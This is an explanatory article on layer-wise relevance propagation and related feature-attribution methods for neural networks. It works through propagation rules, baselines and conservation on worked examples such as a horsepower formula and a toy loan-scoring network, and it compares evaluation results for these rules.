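# Layer-wise relevance propagation and related feature-attribution methods: how the scores are computed, displayed and understood

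## What does it mean to divide a prediction among its inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. It takes the number that the network computed for one input, such as a photograph, and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Relevance is positive if the pixel counts for the prediction and negative if it counts against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers.

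LRP is one of a family of methods, called feature attribution, that score how much each input of a model contributed to one prediction. Users usually see the scores as a bar chart, a sentence with some of its words in colour, or a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its score. The accuracy of the scores and people's understanding of the display are separate issues, but both depend on what it means for an input to have a "share" of a prediction. There is a good answer for simple models but no single answer for neural networks, and much of the design of LRP follows from this.

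### What a network computes

A model here is a formula that turns numbers into other numbers. Its inputs, called features, might be the brightness values of pixels or the entries on a loan form. Training adjusts the formula until it fits a set of examples. LRP analyzes the trained formula without changing it.

A neural network builds its formula out of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights and biases. The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum, and the result is called the neuron's activation. A very common activation function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a neuron with inputs 2, −1 and 3 and weights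 −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is −2.0, so with ReLU the neuron outputs 0.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first holds the inputs, each later layer computes its activations from the one before, and the last holds the output. A network that sorts images into classes has one output neuron per class, whose raw value is the class's logit. A further function converts the logits into probabilities, for instance 85% dog, 13% cat and 2% horse. Attribution methods usually divide the logit rather than the probability, because the last layer computes the logit as a sum, which is easier to divide. The same increase in a logit also changes the probability a lot near 50% but hardly at all near 99%.

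### The linear case

The simplest model has one weight per input and no activation function:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

*Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the PredictionsPlot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a real formula that predicts a car's horsepower from its top speed, length and engine displacement. The table applies that formula to two imaginary cars.

| Input | Weight | Car A | Contribution | Car B | Contribution |
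|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (mph) | 2.466 | 120 | +295.9 | 150 | +369.9 |
| Length (m) | −13.13 | 4.5 | −59.1 | 4.9 | −64.3 |
| Displacement (cc) | 0.063 | 2,000 | +126.0 | 3,000 | +189.0 |
| Bias | | | −206.9 | | −206.9 |
| Predicted horsepower | | | 155.9 | | 287.7 |

The natural way to divide the 155.9 is to give each input the term it adds to the sum, $R_i = w_i x_i$. The model only adds these terms, so the division accounts for the whole computation. We can check a contribution by setting its input to zero, which changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The contribution therefore equals the leave-one-out score (the change in the output when one input is removed).

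The weights alone don't show how important each input is because, as Rousseeuw points out, their size depends on the units. Length has by far the largest weight in the table but the smallest contribution. Measuring length in centimetres shrinks its weight to −0.1313 but leaves its contribution to car A's prediction at −59.1.

The weight measures sensitivity, the amount by which the output changes per unit of change in the input. Someone who wants to know how to raise a prediction needs this. But in a linear model the sensitivities are the same for car A, car B and every other car, so they can't explain why one got 156 and the other 288. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) separates two questions about a picture of a car: what would make the image more or less a car, which sensitivity answers, and what makes it a car, which a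 division of the score answers.

In a neural network, the sensitivities vary from one input to the next, but the two questions are still different. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares sensitivity and LRP scores on a photograph of a scooter. The scooter score was highly sensitive to the empty street in the background, presumably because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise it. But the street contained no scooter, and LRP assigned relevance only to scooter-like structures.

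Even for a linear model, the contributions depend on the choice of a reference input, called the baseline. The product $w_i x_i$ measures from zero, but a car with a top speed of zero is an odd point of comparison. Rousseeuw instead measures from the average car, which makes the contribution $w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. If the average car reached 130 mph, car A's top speed would contribute −24.7 horsepower rather than +295.9. Both figures are correct, because top speed accounts for a lot of car A's horsepower and also for some of the gap by which car A falls short of the average. A contribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

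### One prediction or the whole model

A linear model's weights describe it for every input, while a list of contributions describes one prediction. LRP explains one prediction at a time, but some other methods for neural networks try to describe the whole model. One searches for an input that makes the "car" output as large as possible, which yields a kind of prototype car. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that such a prototype is of little use for understanding a particular example, such as one near the decision boundary.

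Rousseeuw's analysis of 1,000 German loan applications shows how inputs affect predictions across all applications and for one applicant in the same chart. Across all applications, the purpose of the loan affects the predicted chance of success the most. One applicant was a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan to buy a television. Relative to the average prediction, every input except the high interest rate raised her predicted chance of success, which was over 90%. She could not have learned this from the ranking for the whole model. The reverse mistake is probably more common, where people use one applicant's chart to judge how the model treats others, even though it is weak evidence of that.

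### Inputs that matter only jointly

If every layer of a network is linear, its prediction can still be divided among the inputs using $w_i x_i$ as before. Google's *Neural networks*, a lesson in its introductory course, shows that a linear calculation on the results of linear calculations is still linear. One could therefore multiply out the layers to get a single weight per input. Activation functions prevent this, but they also make networks useful because they allow the effect of one input to depend on another.

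Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ to show how dividing a prediction among its inputs can go wrong. If x = 3 and y = 4, the output is 12. Setting either input to zero loses all 12, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 24, twice the output. At the baseline (0, 0), changing either input alone has no effect, so sensitivity gives each a score of 0. Giving each input 6 would add up correctly and looks fair, since the formula treats x and y alike, but that split is a convention and doesn't follow from the multiplication itself.

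Even a single ReLU neuron can have the same problem. With two inputs of 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it outputs 1. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so in that sense each input is responsible for the whole output.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this difficulty in 1974 about attempts to say how much of a person's height comes from genes and how much from environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one of them only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Where causes interact, he concludes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

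For neural networks, this is a serious objection to reading relevance as a measured quantity, like a weight in grams, but less clearly an objection to computing it. In the multiplication example, we can say exactly what happens without x and what happens without y, but there is no unique way to give x and y scores that add up to the output. An attribution method that requires the scores to add up must therefore impose further conditions, and we can ask whether those conditions are sensible and whether the resulting scores are useful.

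When a model is only mildly curved, the linear method still works approximately. The function is treated as straight near a baseline, and each input's score is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that input there. Samek and colleagues' 2020 review does this for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. The approximation is much less reliable for deep networks. When the review applies a well-known image network to successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the sensitivities of the "barbell" output change far faster than the output itself, so scores based directly on them would be noisy.

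### Conditions on a good division

Since no formula for the share is simply given, researchers have gone about it from the other end and listed what the scores should satisfy. Samek and colleagues ask for three things, all of them aspects of faithfulness, which is how well the scores reflect what the model actually computes:

- Conservation: the relevances add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. The total then stands for all the evidence at the output. "Approximately" leaves room for parts that belong to no input, such as the bias of −206.9 in the horsepower formula.
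- Dependence on both model and data: a feature gets relevance when it is present in this input and the model uses it. The same feature can therefore be relevant in one image and irrelevant in another.
- Meaningful signs: positive relevance marks features that support the prediction, and negative relevance marks features that contradict it. If a network classifies a photograph as urban, buildings and pedestrians should score positive and trees or wild animals negative.

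In a linear model, $w_i x_i$ meets all three if the bias is ignored. Even in this model, sensitivity meets none of them. It doesn't depend on the input's value, its scores don't add up to the output, and in its usual forms (the square or the absolute value of the weight) it has no sign to interpret. Samek and colleagues don't present their list as final, and they say the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation.

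Conservation is the easiest of the three to check, and it is tempting to treat it as proof that a division is right. Bach and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that it is not. Their counterexample divides the output of a linear model in proportion to the absolute size of each term:

$$R_i = f(x) \cdot \frac{|w_i x_i|}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

For car A, this gives top speed 95.9, length 19.2 and displacement 40.8. The scores add up to 155.9, as they should, but length gets a positive score even though the formula subtracts 59.1 for it. Every input's score has the same sign as the output, whatever the model does with that input. In an image classifier where a positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "no cat", every pixel of a cat picture would count as evidence for the cat, including the pixels that lowered the output.

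Bach and colleagues offer a better division for the linear case, which gives each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias, $R_i = w_i x_i + b/V$ for V inputs. Car A's length then gets −128.1, with the correct sign, and the total is still 155.9. Spreading the bias over the inputs makes conservation exact, but it can give an input the wrong sign. If car A had a 1,000 cc engine, displacement would add 63 horsepower to the prediction, but its third of the bias is −69, so its relevance would be −6, as if the engine reduced the car's power.

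Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a formula. The relevance at the output is the output itself. Each neuron passes all of its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, and each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, so the relevances in every layer add up to the same total. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where no current is lost at a junction, so all the current that enters at one end comes out at the others. Going layer by layer also makes the problem easier, because a single layer is just a set of weighted sums followed by a simple activation function, which is much closer to the linear case than the whole network is.

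These constraints allow many ways to divide a prediction. The sums alone would permit the same-sign division above, and Bach and colleagues state the requirement on signs separately. They also mention another possible condition, that a neuron which contributed more in the forward pass should not receive less relevance. They state explicitly that "different algorithms with different resulting solutions may be admissible". Two people can therefore run LRP on the same network and photograph, both follow the definition, and get different heatmaps. A relevance score is fully specified only when one also knows the propagation rule, which is the formula for dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

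## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

LRP runs the network forward once, then works backwards from the output using a propagation rule. The simplest rule, LRP-0, applies the linear division from the horsepower formula to each neuron separately. Most other rules modify LRP-0 because its scores become noisy in deep networks.

### The forward pass

A toy network that scores loan applications is small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, in scaled units: income is 1, years employed is 2 and debt is 1. Two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) feed one output, and there are no biases:

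$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2 \cdot \text{income} + \text{years} - \text{debt})$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-\text{income} + \text{years} + \text{debt})$$

$$f = 2h_1 - h_2$$

| | Income | Years | Debt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to $h_1$ | +2 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Contribution to $h_2$ | −1 | +2 | +1 | 2 |

The output then adds 2 × 3 = 6 from $h_1$ and −1 × 2 = −2 from $h_2$, so the loan score is 4. Each of these terms is a contribution $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the activation of neuron j times the weight of its connection to neuron k. An input's activation is its value. LRP uses the contributions again in the backward pass, so the software keeps the activations in memory.

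### Which output to explain

The loan network has only one output, but an image classifier can have a thousand, so someone has to choose which one to start from. Samek and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class. If the prediction is wrong, they suggest starting from the correct class instead, to see what evidence the network found for it. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short description by some of the method's developers, notes that LRP can produce a heatmap for any class.

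Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) uses LRP to explain how VGG-16, a 16-layer image network used in much LRP research, classifies a photograph of a castle. The logit is 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". The tutorial keeps the 11.0 and sets the other 999 outputs to zero before propagating relevance back through the network. In the resulting heatmap, the outline of the castle has positive relevance and a traffic sign has negative relevance.

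This divides up the score of 11.0 for "castle" but doesn't explain why "castle" beat "church", since much of the evidence for a castle is presumably also evidence for a church. Explaining the preference would require dividing up the difference of 1.5, by starting with +11.0 at the "castle" output and −9.5 at the "church" output.

### The backward pass with LRP-0

LRP-0 gives each neuron a share of the relevance above it in proportion to its contribution:

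$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k$$

The fraction is neuron j's share of the total input to neuron k. The outer sum adds up the relevance that j receives from all the neurons it feeds.

In the loan network, the output's relevance starts at its value, 4. This value is the sum of +6 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$, so $h_1$ gets a relevance of 6/4 × 4 = 6 and $h_2$ gets −2/4 × 4 = −2. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance.

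Each hidden neuron now divides its relevance among the inputs in the same way. The contributions to $h_1$ add up to 3 and those to $h_2$ add up to 2:

| | Income | Years | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $h_1$ | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | −1/3 × 6 = −2 | 6 |
| From $h_2$ | −1/2 × (−2) = 1 | 2/2 × (−2) = −2 | 1/2 × (−2) = −1 | −2 |
| Relevance | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |

Income gets positive relevance even from $h_2$, because it lowers $h_2$ and $h_2$ lowers the score. Years employed contributes +4 through one neuron and −2 through the other, but the final explanation shows only their sum, 2.

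In practice, software handles a whole layer at once. Montavon breaks the computation into four steps, which for the hidden layer of the loan network are:

1. Add up the contributions to each neuron: 3 and 2.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its sum: 6/3 = 2 and −2/2 = −1.
3. Send these ratios back through the weights and add them up at each input. Income gets 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5, years gets 1 and debt gets −3.
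4. Multiply by the input values 1, 2 and 1, which gives 5, 2 and −3.

The numbers in step 3 are the sensitivities of the score. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the network computes 5 · income + years − 3 · debt. Each input's LRP-0 score is therefore the input times its sensitivity. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that this holds for any network made of ReLU neurons and max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values). This is fine for the loan network, but in a deep network sensitivities can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, which makes the LRP-0 scores noisy.

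### Seven rules

The choice of rule for a layer depends partly on the layer's type. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Image networks like VGG-16 start with many convolutional layers and end with a few fully connected ones.

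Samek and colleagues list seven rules. In the table, a superscript plus keeps only positive values and sets the rest to zero, and a superscript minus does the same for negative values.

| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that goes to $j$ | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_j z_{jk}}$ | Near the output |
| Epsilon | $\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_j z_{jk} \pm \epsilon}$ | Fully connected and upper convolutional layers |
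| Gamma | $\frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_j a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}$ | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta | $\alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j z_{jk}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_j z_{jk}^-}$ | Convolutional layers |
| Flat | $\frac{1}{n}$ for $n$ inputs | Lowest layers |
| $w^2$ | $\frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_j w_{jk}^2}$ | First layer, inputs of any value |
| $z^B$ | $\frac{x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_j (x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-)}$ | First layer, pixels |

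If a neuron receives contributions of +100 and −99, they sum to 1, and LRP-0 assigns its two inputs 100 times and −99 times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues note that these multiples grow without limit as the sum approaches zero. Their epsilon rule prevents this by adding a constant ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. This mostly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 1, the multiples drop to 50 and −49.5, while a neuron whose contributions add up to 100 loses only about 1% of its relevance.

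The relevance that ε absorbs is not passed on to the inputs. With ε = 1 in both layers of the loan network, the output's denominator is 5 rather than 4, so $h_1$ gets 4.8 and $h_2$ gets −1.6. The hidden neurons then divide by 4 and 3 rather than 3 and 2. The inputs get about 2.93, 1.33 and −1.73, which add up to 2.53 rather than 4. An ε of 1 is very large for such a small network. Montavon sets ε relative to the typical size of the sums in a layer, for instance a quarter of their root mean square.

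**Gamma.** This rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing, which favors positive contributions without discarding negative ones. With γ = 1, positive weights double and the output's contributions become +12 and −2, so $h_1$ gets 12/10 × 4 = 4.8 and $h_2$ gets −0.8. The final scores are about 2.90, 2.10 and −1.01. They add up to 4 because the numerator and the denominator use the same modified weights.

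**Alpha-beta.** This rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with weights α and β. The two must satisfy α − β = 1 for conservation to hold. (Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is the β = 1 of most later work.) The most common choice is α = 1, β = 0, which ignores negative contributions altogether. In the loan network:

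- The only positive contribution to the output is the 6 from $h_1$. So $h_1$ gets 6/6 × 4 = 4, and $h_2$ gets 0.
- The positive contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from income and 2 from years, which add up to 4. Each gets 2/4 × 4 = 2.
- Debt contributed −1 to $h_1$, so it gets 0 there. It gets nothing from $h_2$ either, because $h_2$ has no relevance to pass on.

The result is (2, 2, 0). This rule leaves debt out of the explanation, even though the applicant's score would be 7 rather than 4 without the debt. The scores still satisfy conservation, since 2 + 2 + 0 is also 4. An applicant who saw them would reasonably conclude that paying off the debt wouldn't help.

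With α = 2, β = 1, debt again gets a negative score, about −10.67, while income gets 12 and years gets 2.67. The signs now match those of LRP-0, but large positive and negative scores cancel to give the same total of 4, and this cancellation can get worse with every layer. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Worsening cancellation across layers may be part of the reason.

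| Rule (in both layers) | Income | Years | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Epsilon = 1 | 2.93 | 1.33 | −1.73 | 2.53 |
| Gamma = 1 | 2.90 | 2.10 | −1.01 | 4 |
| Alpha = 1, beta = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha = 2, beta = 1 | 12 | 2.67 | −10.67 | 4 |

The gamma rule's scores lie between those of LRP-0 and the rule with α = 1, β = 0, and they approach (2, 2, 0) as γ grows. Even a moderate γ can change the order of importance. In this example, debt outweighs years employed under LRP-0 but not when γ = 1.

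The **flat** rule spreads each neuron's relevance equally over its inputs. If LRP-0 handles the output layer of the loan network and the flat rule handles the first layer, every input gets 1.33, so the scores are useless for telling the inputs apart. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls the rule unsuitable for fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer, however, a neuron's inputs all come from one patch, so an equal spread still marks the right area. Applying the rule to more layers makes the heatmap coarser, so that it marks the region with the cat rather than the pattern of its fur.

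The first layer has two rules of its own because the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that activations are zero or positive. This is true after a ReLU but often false for pixels, because many networks rescale brightness to a range that includes negative numbers. A negative pixel value times a positive weight gives a negative contribution, which gamma would strengthen rather than weaken.

The $w^2$-rule avoids the problem by ignoring the input values and dividing relevance in proportion to the squared weights. With LRP-0 applied above it, the loan inputs get scores of 3.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The $z^B$-rule uses the lowest and highest values that each input can take, $l$ and $h$, and measures each input from whichever bound would lower the neuron's value most. If the loan inputs can range from 0 to 3, the modified contribution of debt to $h_1$ is (1 − 3) × (−1) = 2, the same as for income and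 years. With LRP-0 applied above it, the final scores are 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6.

Debt now has the highest positive score of the three, whereas LRP-0 gave it −3. The score differs because the baseline has changed, and this applicant owes 1 when they could have owed 3. That kind of comparison often makes sense for pixels, because a black pixel is also information. In Montavon's tutorial, a network that recognizes handwritten digits classifies a "3", and the $z^B$-rule gives positive relevance to two bars of empty background beside it. If those pixels were lit, the digit would probably look like an 8.

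### Why rules differ by depth

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Most practitioners now use a combination of rules, called a composite, because a single rule tends to fail in one of two ways.

LRP-0 is unstable in deep networks. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The noise changed the LRP-0 scores by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

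Using α = 1, β = 0 in every layer gives clean heatmaps, but they hardly depend on the class being explained. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give VGG-16 a photograph of a cat and a dog and compute one heatmap for "tiger cat" and another for "Bernese mountain dog". The two heatmaps highlight much the same areas. The rule assigns relevance to whichever neurons are strongly active, which are the same for both classes, and it discards the negative contributions that distinguish a cat from a dog.

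A composite uses LRP-0 or epsilon near the output, where the network separates classes and negative contributions matter, and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that the positive or negative effect of each pixel is hard to identify in those layers, so assigning relevance to groups of pixels is more practical. For VGG-16, Montavon uses LRP-0 for the three fully connected layers, epsilon for the upper six convolutional layers, gamma for the next six and $z^B$ for the first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses LRP to find models that rely on accidental cues, has a similar sequence of epsilon, gamma and $z^B$.

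Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites are better, since until then people had mostly judged them by eye. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box that annotators had drawn around the object. The figures below are for photographs in which the box covers at most a quarter of the image.

| Rule | Pascal VOC photographs, CaffeNet | ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 |
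|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat at the input) | 31% | 40% |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 24% | 24% |
| α = 1, β = 0 everywhere | 16% | 31% |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 10% | 13% |

The composite is best in both columns, but LRP-0 does worse than α = 1, β = 0 on ImageNet and better on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's weak result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, and the weak result of α = 1, β = 0 on Pascal VOC to photographs that contain several kinds of objects, all of which the rule tends to highlight. The test assumes that the networks base their predictions on the object rather than the background. To check this, the researchers covered one or the other and found that the logit fell more when they covered the object. This supports the assumption on average, though a network can use the background in particular photographs.

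I wouldn't treat the standard composite as correct for every network, and neither do its developers.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared single rules and composites on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. Samek and colleagues report that α = 1, β = 0 did best there, and that epsilon worked well for a network that classifies text. Although α = 1, β = 0 hid the debt in the earlier example, they suggest starting with it in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameters to tune.

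*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) objects that the choice of rules is ultimately up to the user. It also objects that composites only partly solve the class problem, because the layers with positive-only rules still produce a fixed pattern that the rules above them can only rescale. Many of the rules have a theoretical derivation, but it doesn't settle which one to use where.

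### Biases, pooling and batch normalization

LRP usually treats a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. It receives a share of the relevance like any other neuron, but has no neurons below it to pass that share to. If $h_1$ in the loan network had a bias of +1, its activation would be 4 and the network's score would be 6. Under LRP-0, the inputs would still get 5, 2 and −3, and the bias would keep the remaining 2. Bach and colleagues mention spreading this remainder over the inputs instead. The input scores would then add up to 6, but this risks wrong signs like those in the horsepower example.

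Pooling layers shrink an image by summarizing each small patch in one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the largest value because only that value affected the output. Montavon instead treats max-pooling as average pooling when propagating relevance backward. If a patch contains 5, 4, 1 and 0, winner-take-all gives all the relevance to the 5, while Montavon's method gives the four values 50%, 40%, 10% and 0%. Winner-take-all is closer to what the network computed, but the relevance can shift abruptly to a different pixel when two values are nearly tied.

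Batch normalization rescales a neuron's values using an average and a spread recorded during training. These numbers are fixed after training, so the operation is just a multiplication and an addition. One can therefore merge it into the weights and bias of the neighbouring layer before running LRP, without changing the network's predictions. Samek and colleagues describe this merging as typical. *CLEVR-XAI* also tried keeping the batch normalization layers separate and applying the same rule to them as to convolutional layers.

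Merging is an example of canonization, which rewrites a trained network in an equivalent form that suits the LRP rules better. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) extended canonization to newer image networks and found that it did not improve the explanations for every architecture. Merging can change the scores even though both forms of the network give the same output for every input, because the gamma and alpha-beta rules depend on the signs of individual weights, which merging can change.

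The rules also depend on the activation function. In ConvNeXt, a more recent image network whose hidden values can be positive or negative, Gibaru and Nyiri found that a rule that keeps only positive contributions lost part of the output. They got the highest faithfulness score with a version of the alpha-beta rule in which α varies from neuron to neuron, so that more active neurons send more of their relevance to positive contributions.

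### Residual connections

Many image networks, including ResNet, contain residual connections. A block of layers computes a change to its input, a skip connection carries the input around the block, and the network adds the two. When LRP propagates relevance backwards through this addition, it must divide the relevance between the block and the skip connection.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare an equal split with a split in proportion to absolute size:

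$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|h_{\text{skip}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|} R \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{|h_{\text{block}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|} R$$

Suppose the skip connection carries +3, the block adds −2, and the resulting value of 1 has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 would give them relevances of +3 and −2. The proportional split gives them 0.6 and 0.4, which avoids the large opposing scores but assigns the block positive relevance for lowering the value. Bach and colleagues used the same formula as their example of a division that conserves relevance but gets the signs wrong. The loss of sign matters less here because Otsuki and colleagues already use a positive-only rule in the other layers.

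The evaluation used a score that is high if revealing the most relevant pixels quickly raises the predicted probability and hiding them quickly lowers it. On ImageNet, the method scored 54.5, compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, and 1.1 for conventional LRP. Splitting the relevance equally scored 51.7, and sending no relevance through skip connections that copy their input unchanged scored 51.0.

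So the way of splitting made a fairly small difference. A larger difference came from a final step that rounds the relevances to a few levels, to even out values that would otherwise concentrate in irrelevant spots. One version scored 51.0 with rounding and 37.6 without it, about the same as Grad-CAM. Much of the lead over Grad-CAM therefore seems to come from processing the finished heatmap rather than from the propagation rule.

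### Cost

LRP needs one forward pass and roughly one backward pass, like the one that computes gradients during training. Leave-one-out scoring needs a separate run of the network for every input feature, so removing the pixels of a 224 × 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 runs. According to Samek and colleagues, LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

LRP's running time grows with the size of the network roughly as a single backward pass does, but it can be noticeably slower by a constant factor. Some rules need several versions of the same step. For $z^B$, Montavon's code runs the first layer three times, once for the pixels and once for each bound. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports speeds on VGG-16 of 157 images per second for a plain gradient, 29 for the LRP library Zennit, 22 for the paper's own system, DynamicLRP,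 and 9 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

Programming LRP for a new architecture can take more effort than running it, because every type of layer needs a rule. DynamicLRP reduces this work by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, rather than for whole layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 networks. Addition is difficult to handle because LRP needs the numbers that were added to divide the relevance between them, but software that computes gradients doesn't need to store them. Lee and Millan Arias recover the missing numbers from elsewhere in the network, then split the relevance according to their absolute size, as Otsuki and colleagues do.

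## Is there a principle behind the propagation rules?

The best-known justification for LRP's rules is deep Taylor decomposition, which interprets each rule as a comparison between a neuron's actual inputs and a reference point. Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) because they considered the original choice of rules mainly heuristic. In their theory, choosing a rule means choosing a reference point, so the theory's value depends on whether there is a principled way to choose that point.

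### One expansion for the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion is the method described earlier for mildly curved models, which treats the function as straight near a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})$$

The terms in the sum are the scores, and the derivative in each term measures how sensitive the output is to that input. A reference point where the output is zero is called a root point, and using one makes the scores add up to roughly the whole output. The scores leave out whatever the linear approximation misses, such as the joint effect of x and y in x · y.

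Even the linear horsepower formula has many root points. If car A had a top speed of 56.8 mph instead of 120, its predicted horsepower would be zero, so compared with that car, top speed accounts for all 155.9 horsepower. Shrinking the engine alone would bring the prediction to zero only at a displacement of −475 cc, which is impossible. A root point should therefore be a possible input, and preferably one close to the actual input. For a photograph of a building, Montavon and colleagues imagine a root point that is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

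Such a point is hard to find for a deep network. Searching for the nearest image with an output of zero is slow and can fail, or can end at an image that looks identical to the original, because tiny, well-chosen changes to the pixels can change a network's output a lot. Samek and colleagues add that only a few of the many reachable root points are meaningful, and that the sensitivities of deep networks are noisy.

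For ReLU networks without biases, an easy solution is to fade the whole image towards zero. The scores then add up to the output, but the almost blank image is far from the original photograph. Samek and colleagues attribute spurious negative scores to this distance.

Montavon and colleagues tried a single Taylor expansion on a small network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Their reference was the nearest image that reduced the output by at least 90%. The scores were mostly positive but lost a large fraction of the relevance, and the heatmaps became noisy and incomplete when the network had a second nonlinear layer. The search for a reference image required too much computation to run on the image networks CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

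### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately. The relevance of neuron k depends on the activations in the layer below, but in a complicated way, since those activations affect the rest of the forward pass and the whole backward pass down to k. The theory replaces this dependence with a simple model, in which relevance is the neuron's activation times a constant:

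$$R_k \approx a_k c_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big) \cdot c_k$$

The approximation that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant is exact at the output, where relevance equals activation and the constant is 1. For lower layers, Samek and colleagues argue by induction. If the approximation holds in one layer, then LRP-0, epsilon and gamma all give each neuron in the layer below a relevance equal to its activation times some factor. This factor depends on the activations only through two nested sums over many neurons, so it should change little when a few activations change. The argument makes it plausible to treat the factor as constant, but it doesn't bound the error.

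Once $c_k$ is fixed, the expansion is easy. The function is zero where the neuron is off and straight where it is on, so there are no higher-order terms to lose. Neuron j receives

$$(a_j - \tilde{a}_j) \, w_{jk} \, c_k$$

The epsilon rule follows from a reference point that is a small multiple of the actual activations, $\tilde{a}_j = \delta a_j$, with $\delta = \epsilon / (a_k + \epsilon)$. Substituting this gives

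$$(1 - \delta) \, a_j w_{jk} c_k = \frac{a_k}{a_k + \epsilon} \, z_{jk} c_k = \frac{z_{jk}}{a_k + \epsilon} R_k$$

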